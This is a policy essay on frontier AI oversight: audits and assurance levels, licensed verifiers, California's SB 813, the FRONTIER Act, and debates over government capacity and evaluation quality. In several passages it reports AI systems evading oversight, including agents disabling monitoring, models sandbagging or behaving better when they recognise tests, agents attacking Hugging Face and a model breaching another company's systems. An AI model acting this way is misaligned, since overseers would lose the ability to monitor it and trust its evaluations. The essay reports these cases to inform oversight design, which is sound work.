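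Courts could add to demand for audits. A company that deploys AI today may have to persuade a jury years later that it took reasonable care, and nobody has settled what reasonable care means for these systems. An audit would record, at the time of deployment, that the company followed a recognised practice. Developers could use the same record to argue that the fault lay with a customer. Investors could use audits to decide where to invest, and insurers could offer better terms on audited models.

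A careful developer also has a reason to want its rivals audited, because customers may blame the whole industry for one company's failure. After a Chinese producer sold baby formula contaminated with melamine in 2008, thousands of babies went to hospital, and many Chinese families still preferred foreign milk more than a decade later. American aviation leaders supported the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed the industry needed federal safety standards to reach its commercial potential. In the earlier example of five developers and a shared auditing body, each developer would vote for the penalty if customers would blame all five for one developer's failure.

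Much of this case depends on people finding out when something goes wrong. Parents could see that their children were ill, and passengers could read about a crash. But a developer can hide failures that happen inside its own network, and it loses little trust over failures nobody hears about. So the commercial reasons for audits are stronger for harms that reach the public than for internal failures that only an auditor could find.

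### How an audit would work

An audit starts with a contract that sets its scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors as a whole to cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- behaviour that the developer did not intend
- theft of, or tampering with, models and data
- harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm.

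They leave out wider social changes, such as the gradual loss of skills as people hand their work to machines.

They also want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one product can give a misleading picture of the company. A developer's public chatbot might pass every test while a more capable internal model runs with fewer safeguards, or the public service might be well protected while the model's weights sit on a poorly guarded server. Auditors would therefore examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Hardware records are useful because an undisclosed training run should show up as computing power the company cannot account for.

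The auditor then needs something to check the company against, which can be the company's own safety policy, the law or good practice in the industry. A company that promises very little can keep all its promises, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge its practices against outside standards as well as check its claims. But nobody has yet agreed on a set of criteria detailed enough for frontier AI.

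Auditors also need access. At a minimum, they must be able to send the model large numbers of queries, including to a version without its safeguards, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have carried out a dangerous request. A deeper audit would also cover the company's records, including incident reports and minutes of meetings. An auditor who suspects that managers overruled the safety team before a release could read the minutes and then ask the people who were there.

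Developers worry that the material they show auditors will leak. To reduce that risk, auditors can work on the company's premises or on computers it issues, and can divide the most sensitive material among members of the team. The company must not watch the tests or train its models on the questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets each side keep its material secret from the other, but only with small models. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

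Auditors choose their own test methods. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down their questions and success criteria before seeing any results, so that they can't adjust the criteria afterwards. Auditors repeat some of the developer's own tests, attack the safeguards as a determined criminal would, and look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. They also need to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public uses.

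A finding can go out of date within days, because a developer may change a filter or give a model a new tool at any time. The proposal is to check each thing about as often as it changes. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, review a model again after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safeguards in place, and would lapse when any of them no longer held. There is no agreement on how big a change must be to make a finding lapse.

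In the last step, the auditor drafts a report. The company can correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor keeps a record of the company's objections. The report sets out the scope, anything the company put off limits and why, the auditor's conclusions and reasoning, how confident the auditor is, and what the company should fix. The board receives the full report, and the public receives a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

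### What each level of audit can find

An auditor who spends three weeks with a chatbot cannot know as much as one who has worked inside the company for three years. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much to trust a clean report.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled probing; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
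| AAL-2 | Months; internal documents, samples of logs, interviews across several teams | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; policies that staff do not follow | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to all models, records and staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
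| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer claims that its models cannot reliably help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor could report only that a few weeks of testing one model turned up no evidence against the claim. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and that staff had followed the rules for approving this release. It would need an AAL-3 audit to say that the company had no larger, unreported model in training. An AAL-4 finding is meant to hold even if the company did everything it could to cheat. Brundage and colleagues envision using AAL-4 for purposes such as checking whether the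 United States and China were keeping to an agreement on AI.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-1 is already in use, and they count the research organisation METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first examples. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year if people invested in it. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They estimated early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but both dates were uncertain and depended on large investments starting soon.

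The published terms of OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research and others fall short of AAL-3, which requires that auditors can investigate anything and that someone other than the audited company pays for the audit.

Audits at the two levels available now assume that the company is not deceiving the auditor and that its records are accurate. The second assumption has become less safe. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that it would probably be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme well enough to undermine an audit. By the autumn, OpenAI had reported agents disabling its monitoring. Even if those agents were not trying to fool an auditor, an honest company could now hand over its logs without knowing that some were missing. An audit based on samples of those logs would probably not reveal the gap.

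### Licensed verifiers

An audit can show whether a company meets a standard, but someone has to set the standard. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, proposed dividing the work between government and private regulators. Companies would have to buy oversight from the private regulators, which the government would license and hold to account. Clark was OpenAI's policy director at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Fathom and the sponsors of several recent bills call such private regulators independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

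The government first sets an outcome, for example that no model may raise the yearly chance of a successful attack on the power grid by more than a stated amount. It does not tell companies how to achieve this. Private bodies apply for licences and explain what they would require of developers and how they would test it. Each developer picks a licensed verifier, pays it and opens its records to it. The government watches the verifiers more than the developers, and it can revoke the licence of one whose clients keep missing the target. Those clients then have to find another verifier.

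Supporters expect competition among verifiers to improve their methods. Developers would have a reason to switch from a verifier that reads documents once a year to one that finds more faults at lower cost with automatic monitoring. Brundage and colleagues also prefer private auditors because these firms can pay higher salaries than governments and adapt faster, and because governments already hold a great deal of power over AI. They still want a public check on the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that the US Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect financial auditors. A similar body for AI would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

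Competition could also reward leniency, since developers choose their verifiers. The government can revoke licences to deter this, but that works well only if bad verifiers produce visible failures, which is doubtful for catastrophic risks. If a lax verifier had five clients and each had a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster in any year, the government would wait 200 years on average for the first one. It would have to judge verifiers by near misses and minor incidents instead, which requires the reports companies are most reluctant to make and staff who can interpret them.

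Clark and Hadfield would create demand for verifiers by law, while Dean Ball preferred to reward developers for being certified. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed making certification voluntary and protecting certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. A company might accept a great deal of scrutiny in exchange for that protection.

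Brundage and colleagues are wary of such shields, although Ball is one of the paper's 48 authors, who do not all endorse every claim. They think a shield is most justified when a customer knowingly misuses a model and even the best precautions could not have prevented the misuse. They also think a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. Auditors may need legal protection too, because a small firm has good reason to turn down the riskiest clients if a large developer could sue it over an honest report.

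### What the laws require

California has gone furthest with IVOs, but it dropped the reward for developers who use them. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, originally followed a model close to Ball's. Pillsbury, a law firm, described the 2025 version as a "certification shield" that would give developers a defence against certain civil claims if an approved private body had certified their systems. As late as July 2026, the bill would also have created a state AI safety commission, according to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month. The final law includes neither the defence nor the commission.

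LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that SB 813 became law, although at least one account from August 2026 made the understandable mistake of saying it had failed. The Senate's appropriations committee shelved the bill in May 2025 and revived it the following January. On 5 August 2026 the Assembly put it on the suspense file, a list of bills awaiting a decision on cost, where many bills die. It came off the list on 13 August, and on 30 August the Assembly passed it 67 to 6 and the Senate agreed to the changes 39 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September, and it is now Chapter 179 of California's statutes for 2026.

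*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organizations (IVOs) and when they lose that status. Grounds for removal include misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. Companies may pay the IVOs that assess them, but the payment can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. An audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, which is much less protection than a legal defence.

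Sen. McNerney's office called the law a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. As in Clark and Hadfield's plan, the state approves verifiers, but the law sets no level of safety for developers to reach and does not require anyone to use the verifiers. It also drops most of the reward in Ball's plan. Demand will have to come from customers, insurers and investors, so California will be a fair test of whether those groups want audits as much as Brundage and Fathom expect. The results will take a while because the first IVOs may not appear until 2028.

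On the same day, Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, which regulates auditors rather than developers. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers. People will be able to report auditors' misconduct to the state. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

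Other states have mostly stopped short of requiring audits. Connecticut chose a pilot and Virginia a study. New York's RAISE Act and California's earlier frontier AI law, SB 53, rely on developers' disclosures, and neither covers the social harms, such as emotional dependence, that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine. Illinois has a related frontier safety law, SB 315.

The European Union comes closer to requiring an outside check. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators assess their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and could not find one. Under the second exception, a shortage of evaluators would excuse companies from the check.

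The strongest proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that OpenAI supports. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Rep. Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary*, describes three tiers of developer, and each tier must also meet the duties of those below it:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model when it deploys it, and would report critical safety incidents to the government.
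- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, would publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year to check that they follow it.
- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also hire a licensed IVO with access to unredacted records at any time.

The audit fee hardly matters to a developer in the top tier. Spending is counted over three years, so $10 billion averages about $3.3 billion a year, and a $5 million audit would add roughly 0.15%. A developer that resists an audit is more likely worried about delay, leaks or what the auditor might find. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

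The annual audit would check whether a company follows its own framework. The IVO would have the harder job of judging whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and covers weapons, crimes by AI systems acting without meaningful human oversight, and loss of control. It treats that risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This is looser than a fixed limit, because a developer that expects enormous benefits could defend an enormous risk. Two competent verifiers could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they disagreed about its benefits.

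If an IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. The company could contest the order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it, and then in court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Companies would have some protection against a hostile president because no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

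A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs and have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on whether the IVOs were independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would still work for whichever administration was in office, so the commitment problem remains.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including audits and incident reporting. Its targets include the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. This makes OpenAI's support for the bill harder to use as evidence that companies want audits. A developer might want an annual audit for its own sake, or it might accept one to avoid a different set of rules in every state, and its support for the bill doesn't show which. The bill was still a proposal in December 2026. If Congress does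 not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Developers that the market does not reach

Brundage and colleagues concede that markets alone may not be enough to get companies to pay for independent checks, because some frontier developers put little effort into selling to businesses or releasing products at all. They cite Safe Superintelligence Inc., which aims to build very advanced AI and has not made commercial products a priority. It has few customers who could ask for an audit. Its investors could ask for one, but they have put their money into a company that promises not to be distracted by selling products.

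Other developers may have many customers and still gain by cutting corners. In a young industry where profits may be years away, a company may care more about being first than about its reputation with cautious customers. An AAL-2 audit takes months, about as long as the gap between one model and the next, and too few customers may prefer audited models to make up for the delay.

Government purchasing rules would bring in some of these companies, but not those that sell nothing to governments. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest legally requiring audits above some threshold, though they warn that a badly designed requirement could burden developers without making anyone safer. The FRONTIER Act would impose such a requirement, even on companies willing to cut corners, but its audit and IVO provisions apply only to companies with both high revenue and high spending. A laboratory could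 spend billions of dollars on a dangerous model, sell almost nothing and owe no audit under the bill. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by rule, but the bill's summary mentions no power to lower them.

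## The case that governments should build capacity before they write rules

The FRONTIER Act's fixed spending thresholds could miss a dangerous developer that appears two years after Congress sets them. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock say they think such mistakes are hard to avoid when a technology changes so quickly. They want governments to put off most restrictions and use the time to collect information, hire experts and prepare flexible procedures, so they can regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, where Bullock also advises state and federal policymakers.

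The argument starts from four assumptions. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, might arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. A technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight. Finally, the institutions that could provide this oversight take years to build. The argument depends most on the last assumption, because a government that could assemble a competent staff in a month would have no reason to start early.

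Winter and Bullock reject the libertarian view that markets and existing law are enough, pointing out that nobody would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market. They also reject strict rules written in advance, because governments have been bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

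Caleb Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, agrees and quotes their essay. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, he compares capacity to a fire extinguisher, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. He also gives an example of expert advice changing quickly. Two or three years ago, most AI safety researchers wanted developers to train models on alignment research so that the models would understand what people wanted. Many now advise the opposite, because the same material can teach a model to evade safeguards. A law based on the earlier advice would now require something many researchers consider risky.

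### What a prepared government could do

Reporting duties would let officials compare developers' confidential information without having to ask for it. The documents that companies publish under California's and New York's frontier laws cannot include trade secrets or details useful to an attacker. A reporting duty would require companies to send that material to a federal office. The Biden administration proposed one that covered the results of internal safety tests and the measures protecting model weights. An official could have seen if one company guarded its weights much less carefully than the others. The information would still have come from the companies, so Winter and Bullock want audits as the next step.

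Whistleblower protection would let a government hear about dangers that a company hasn't reported. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower law would have done little to help him, because it protects people who report lawbreaking, and a dangerous model may be legal.

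California's SB 53 goes further, but only for staff who assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. A network engineer who noticed that agents had switched off a monitoring system would probably not qualify. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would cover current and former employees and contractors. It would protect them when they report that a company failed to respond to a substantial danger, even if the company broke no law. American railway workers already have similar protection when they report hazards.

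Changes to hiring rules would let a government bring in experts within days. Companies can pay AI specialists many times a government salary, and federal recruitment is slow. Winter and Bullock suggest creating a reserve corps of private experts for emergencies and changing the law on staff exchanges so that agencies could borrow people from companies. Watney would add fast security clearances, since many leading researchers were born abroad and cannot get cleared quickly. Borrowed experts would know the technology, but many would expect to return to the companies they had been examining, which is a common route to regulatory capture.

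Flexible definitions would let an agency keep a law up to date without a new vote. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after reportedly spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind it. An agency with the power to change the definition could have responded within months, while California's legislature would have needed another bill. Winter and Bullock accept that such agencies answer less directly to voters, and they would limit how much power Congress delegates to them.

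They also ask Congress to establish CAISI in law, with more money and a wider mandate, and to leave state AI laws alone until it has federal ones to replace them.

Winter and Bullock deliberately don't ask for wider emergency powers. Many writers on AI governance used to want them, because a runaway system or a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen would require the executive to act quickly. Winter and Bullock point to a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department. In their view, the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against an American company because of its position in a contract negotiation. They acknowledge that a president might need those same powers in a real emergency.

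Leaving these powers out weakens the plan, since a government that learns of a dangerous model still needs legal authority to stop its release. Congress may take too long to grant that authority after the danger appears. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress would be slow to replace any state laws it struck down, noting that only 27 bills became law in 2023. Congress could be just as slow to pass the restrictions they want to decide on later.

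One remedy they mention is the if-then rule, which Congress would pass now but which would take effect only after a stated event. They don't propose an event, though, and admit that people will disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. The FRONTIER Act's suspension orders would provide some of the missing power.

### What preparation is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that capacity costs a government 1 and that there is a 20% chance of a need arising in which a prepared government avoids a loss of 20. The expected gain is 4, or 3 after the cost. Capacity breaks even if the chance is 5% and is worth building if the chance is higher.

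A strict rule adopted today would avoid the same loss, but it would impose costs even if it were never needed. The table uses an assumed cost of 6 for such a rule. It also shows what happens if a prepared government has only a 50% chance of recognising the danger in time. All figures are expected net gains compared with doing nothing.

| Chance that the need arises | Capacity, if the government always acts in time | Capacity, if it acts in time half the time | Strict rule now |
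|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −0.5 | −5 |
| 20% | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 70% | 13 | 6 | 8 |

If the government always acts in time, building capacity is better than the early rule however likely the danger is, because the government imposes restrictions only when they are needed. If it misses half the dangers, the early rule is better once the chance that restrictions will be needed is above 50%. People who want strict rules now may therefore think the danger is likely, doubt that officials will respond in time, or both.

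Watney estimates that a CAISI able to carry out the administration's AI Action Plan would cost about $84 million a year, more than eight times its present budget. That spending would pay for itself if it had an 8.4% chance each year of preventing a $1 billion disaster, or a 0.84% chance of preventing a $10 billion one. Nobody has measured how likely an evaluation office is to prevent a disaster, but even a small effect could justify the price.

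Winter and Bullock go much further. They want governments to spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital, which is why they call their strategy radical. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify the spending a thousand times over.

Their calculation omits the harm the spending could do. An agency built to find dangers might press for a needless restriction. In the illustration, suppose that if the need never arises, a capable agency has a 10% chance of imposing a mistaken rule that costs 20. The expected net gain then falls from 3 to 1.4, and at a 19% chance it falls to about zero. Winter and Bullock accept that regulators who are given the means to act may imagine problems to act on. They would rely on Congress and the White House to restrain the regulators, which would do little to reassure people who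 mainly fear the White House.

If the stakes are high enough to justify almost any amount of spending, they can also justify almost any restriction. Winter and Bullock avoid that conclusion by arguing that the possible benefits of AI may be as large as the risks, so a restriction that delays those benefits could do enormous harm. Their case for building capacity therefore depends on the claim that doing so would hardly slow innovation.

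### Whether industry would let it happen

Supporters of capacity also think this low cost to industry lets them avoid the incentive problem. An audit law would put its costs on a few companies, but taxpayers would pay for most of a better-staffed CAISI, and $84 million is about 25 cents per American. No company would gain much by fighting it. Watney blames "inertia, prioritization, and low political salience" for CAISI's small budget, and thinks capable advocates can overcome all three.

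The Biden reporting rule is their best example. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. When the government invited comments, none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details. Some conservatives objected because the administration had based the rule on the Defense Production Act, a law written for wartime supply. After President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the government abandoned the rule. Its failure fits Watney's explanation better than one based on company lobbying.

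However, public comments show only what companies were willing to say publicly, and a company may worry less about a rule's direct cost than about the restrictions that could follow. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance of a restriction that would cost it 30, and that a better-informed government would be more likely to impose it, raising the chance to 15%. The reporting rule then adds 1.5 to the company's expected costs, even if complying takes only a short email. Such a company has a reason to oppose government capacity because it makes later restrictions more likely.

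Bullock (2026) replies that if public demand for regulation surges, companies may prefer a government that can regulate in a competent and targeted way. Suppose an ignorant government would write a clumsy rule that cost a company 60, while an informed one would write a careful rule that cost it 30. Even if capacity raises the chance of a rule from 10% to 15%, the company's expected cost falls from 6 to 4.5. A company's support for capacity should therefore depend on whether it expects regulation to come anyway. The Hugging Face attack and the November elections have made regulation seem more likely than it did in April, when Winter and Bullock published their essay.

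Congress's record in 2026 doesn't settle the matter. By mid-September the House Science Committee had approved eleven bills from a bipartisan AI package, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told the same outlet that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November (Legal 500 2026, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*).

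Senator Mark Warner used the same procedure for an AI risk management bill on 29 September. Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026). One objection is poor evidence of how much opposition a bill faces, and neither episode shows that AI companies caused the delay.

Legislators can also use the argument for learning before regulating to avoid acting. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate in September to pass a bill requiring advanced AI models to have an emergency off switch. Rand Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and proposed a bipartisan study committee instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

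Paul's objection resembles Winter and Bullock's case against early rules, but a study committee would not give the government a testing laboratory or a right to companies' records. Winter and Bullock say people who want strict rules should also support capacity, because a law that builds capacity is more likely to pass. Kennedy's refusal suggests that some will not, because they expect capacity to become a substitute for rules.

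Companies may have the opposite worry, that a bill to build capacity will turn into a stricter one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act after the election. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes. If OpenAI still supports the bill without the original's broad override of state laws, that will be better evidence that it accepts oversight than its support for the original was.

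### Benefits that arrive after the next election

Politicians may lack a reason to build capacity even if companies don't object. Suppose the illustration's 20% chance that capacity will be needed is spread evenly over ten years, or 2% a year. A member of the House faces voters every two years. If she counts only losses avoided before the next election, capacity is worth 0.8 to her (4% of 20), less than its cost of 1. Over a president's four-year term it is worth 1.6, which would be enough if capacity worked immediately. If it takes three years to build, only the last year counts and the value falls to 0.4. Winter and Bullock's fourth assumption, that institutions take years to build, is their best reason to start early, but it also gives politicians a reason to leave the job to someone else.

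Voters may make this worse, because they notice higher electricity prices but not a disaster that was prevented. Before the midterms, the House voted 417 to 3 to make technology companies pay for the new energy infrastructure their data centres need. Several Republicans in close races had recently signed on as sponsors, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill*. The capacity bills in the House package had no such electoral deadline. The comparison is only suggestive, since the bills differ in other ways and the Senate did not pass the data-centre bill either. A Democrat blocked it because he thought it was too weak.

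Congressional interest in AI has grown since the election. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI failures and advise colleagues on how to respond, Lau and colleagues report. The caucus would draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. A caucus is cheap and quick to set up, so it suits politicians with short terms, but its members will still need technical staff who can check what those contacts tell them.

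Watney suggests that private donors build technical institutions outside government now, without waiting for politicians, and that officials bring them into the bureaucracy later if needed. Donors don't face elections and can fund work that may take ten years to prove useful. Watney expects a shortage of good people rather than money, and he treats METR as a model. His employer would be one of the funders, so the proposal partly describes his own work. A privately funded group can train staff and develop tests before a crisis, but it would need legislation to protect whistleblowers or require companies to hand over models.

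## The case against building these institutions, or building them now

Winter, Bullock and Watney think governments can build capacity with almost no harm to innovation. Their critics expect greater downsides, because new bodies can do harm and perhaps nobody yet knows what they should do. The critics disagree among themselves about what should happen instead. Dean Ball, who has made the most detailed argument for waiting, is also one of AVERI's advisers.

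### Early rules and wrong targets

Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that "regulation invites path dependency". Companies hire people to comply with a rule, officials build careers on enforcing it and investors plan around it, so a mistake gets harder to undo every year.

Ball's main example is concentrated power. Governments worried about rogue AI might make it harder to publish open-weight models. If the greater danger turned out to be a few companies with enormous economic power, those rules would have weakened a check on them. Ball thinks nobody can know yet whether open models will turn out well, and that a government needs more certainty than a private investor does before it acts.

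Rules can also cover the wrong thing. Many proposals apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, and Ball expects such thresholds to become outdated. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes covering large developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball would identify those developers by their research spending, which companies track carefully for tax purposes and tend to overstate. Audits could become outdated just as quickly. Today's models mostly stay the same between releases, but a future model might keep learning as it works, so the version a hospital used would differ from the one an auditor had tested days earlier.

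The body that enforces the rules may be wrong too. Ball expects interest groups to capture a central AI regulator and use it to protect jobs, and cites laws that already block AI mental health services. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, fears censorship. After the midterms he predicted that Democrats would create a federal department to approve every frontier model and demand changes to what the models say, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, did campaign for an agency that could inspect laboratories and block releases, but his plan concerned safety, not speech.

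The best reply to Ball is that governments act before they have better information. In 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, with no statute behind the request. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* that this is what happens when legislators fail to act, and quoted Ball calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. He compared developers to the cryptocurrency firms that came to prefer clear regulation after years of unpredictable enforcement.

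Some institutions are also much easier to undo than others. CAISI has lost its leader and much of its public output without any vote in Congress, so a government testing office seems more likely to decline than to become permanent. Licensed verifiers would earn fees from the rules that created them and would have a strong reason to lobby for them. The lock-in argument therefore applies more strongly to IVOs, which Ball supports, than to CAISI.

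Ball has also shown how waiting might work. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, then supported its successor, SB 53, a year later, after reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) had impressed him. He would act early on whistleblower protection, disclosure and a few well-understood threats, such as attacks by future quantum computers on today's encryption. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from February 2026, he opposed safety standards for frontier models for the time being because he doubted that officials could write good ones. But he pointed out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give nobody the job of checking that developers follow their published plans. He compared this to Walmart publishing its accounts without any auditor ever looking at them. By his estimate, made with an AI model's help, financial audits cost public companies less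 than 0.10% of revenue on average.

Ball argues for private auditors now and government standards later. Until then, a company that promises little would pass its audit, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check companies against outside standards as well as their own promises.

### Whether the tests measure anything

Eastland reported that Sacks has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Part of the administration's distrust concerns the people involved. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described criticism of evaluators' links to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry that AI could cause human extinction. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers. But an evaluator with no such links could still use a bad test.

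Evaluators themselves admit to serious problems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to generalize results much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said accuracy falls when researchers move from testing one model to testing groups of agents. Eric Syphard, who heads AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations ignore how much a model's answers vary and how often its code contains security flaws.

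Models also increasingly recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but behaves well in the 90% of tests it recognises. An auditor who ran 500 tests would expect to see one case of misbehaviour instead of ten, and would have a 37% chance of seeing none. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching.

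These problems weaken a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability much more than a finding that it has one. If a model breaks into a test server, the tester knows it can do so, whatever the test's other faults. But if it fails, the tester may have prompted it badly, or the model may have held back. "Pseudoscience" is therefore a fair description of a certificate that a model is safe, but not of a report that it can hack a server. Findings about what a model tends to do are weaker evidence either way, because an artificial scenario can provoke behaviour that would rarely occur in ordinary use.

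Outside evaluators have produced useful findings despite these limits. METR and Redwood wrote the 91-page account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). Mallen told NPR there is now strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks to pursue goals beyond the task itself. A group that wanted only to frighten people would have little reason to publicise this evidence.

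Some of the weakness comes from the conditions evaluators work under. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says 20 business days are often necessary. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking for standards for independent evaluation. Standards could give evaluators more time, but they can't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

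Careless testing can also cause accidents. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had breached another company's systems after Irregular, an outside firm, misconfigured a cybersecurity test. Any law that sends more evaluators into laboratories should include security rules for them.

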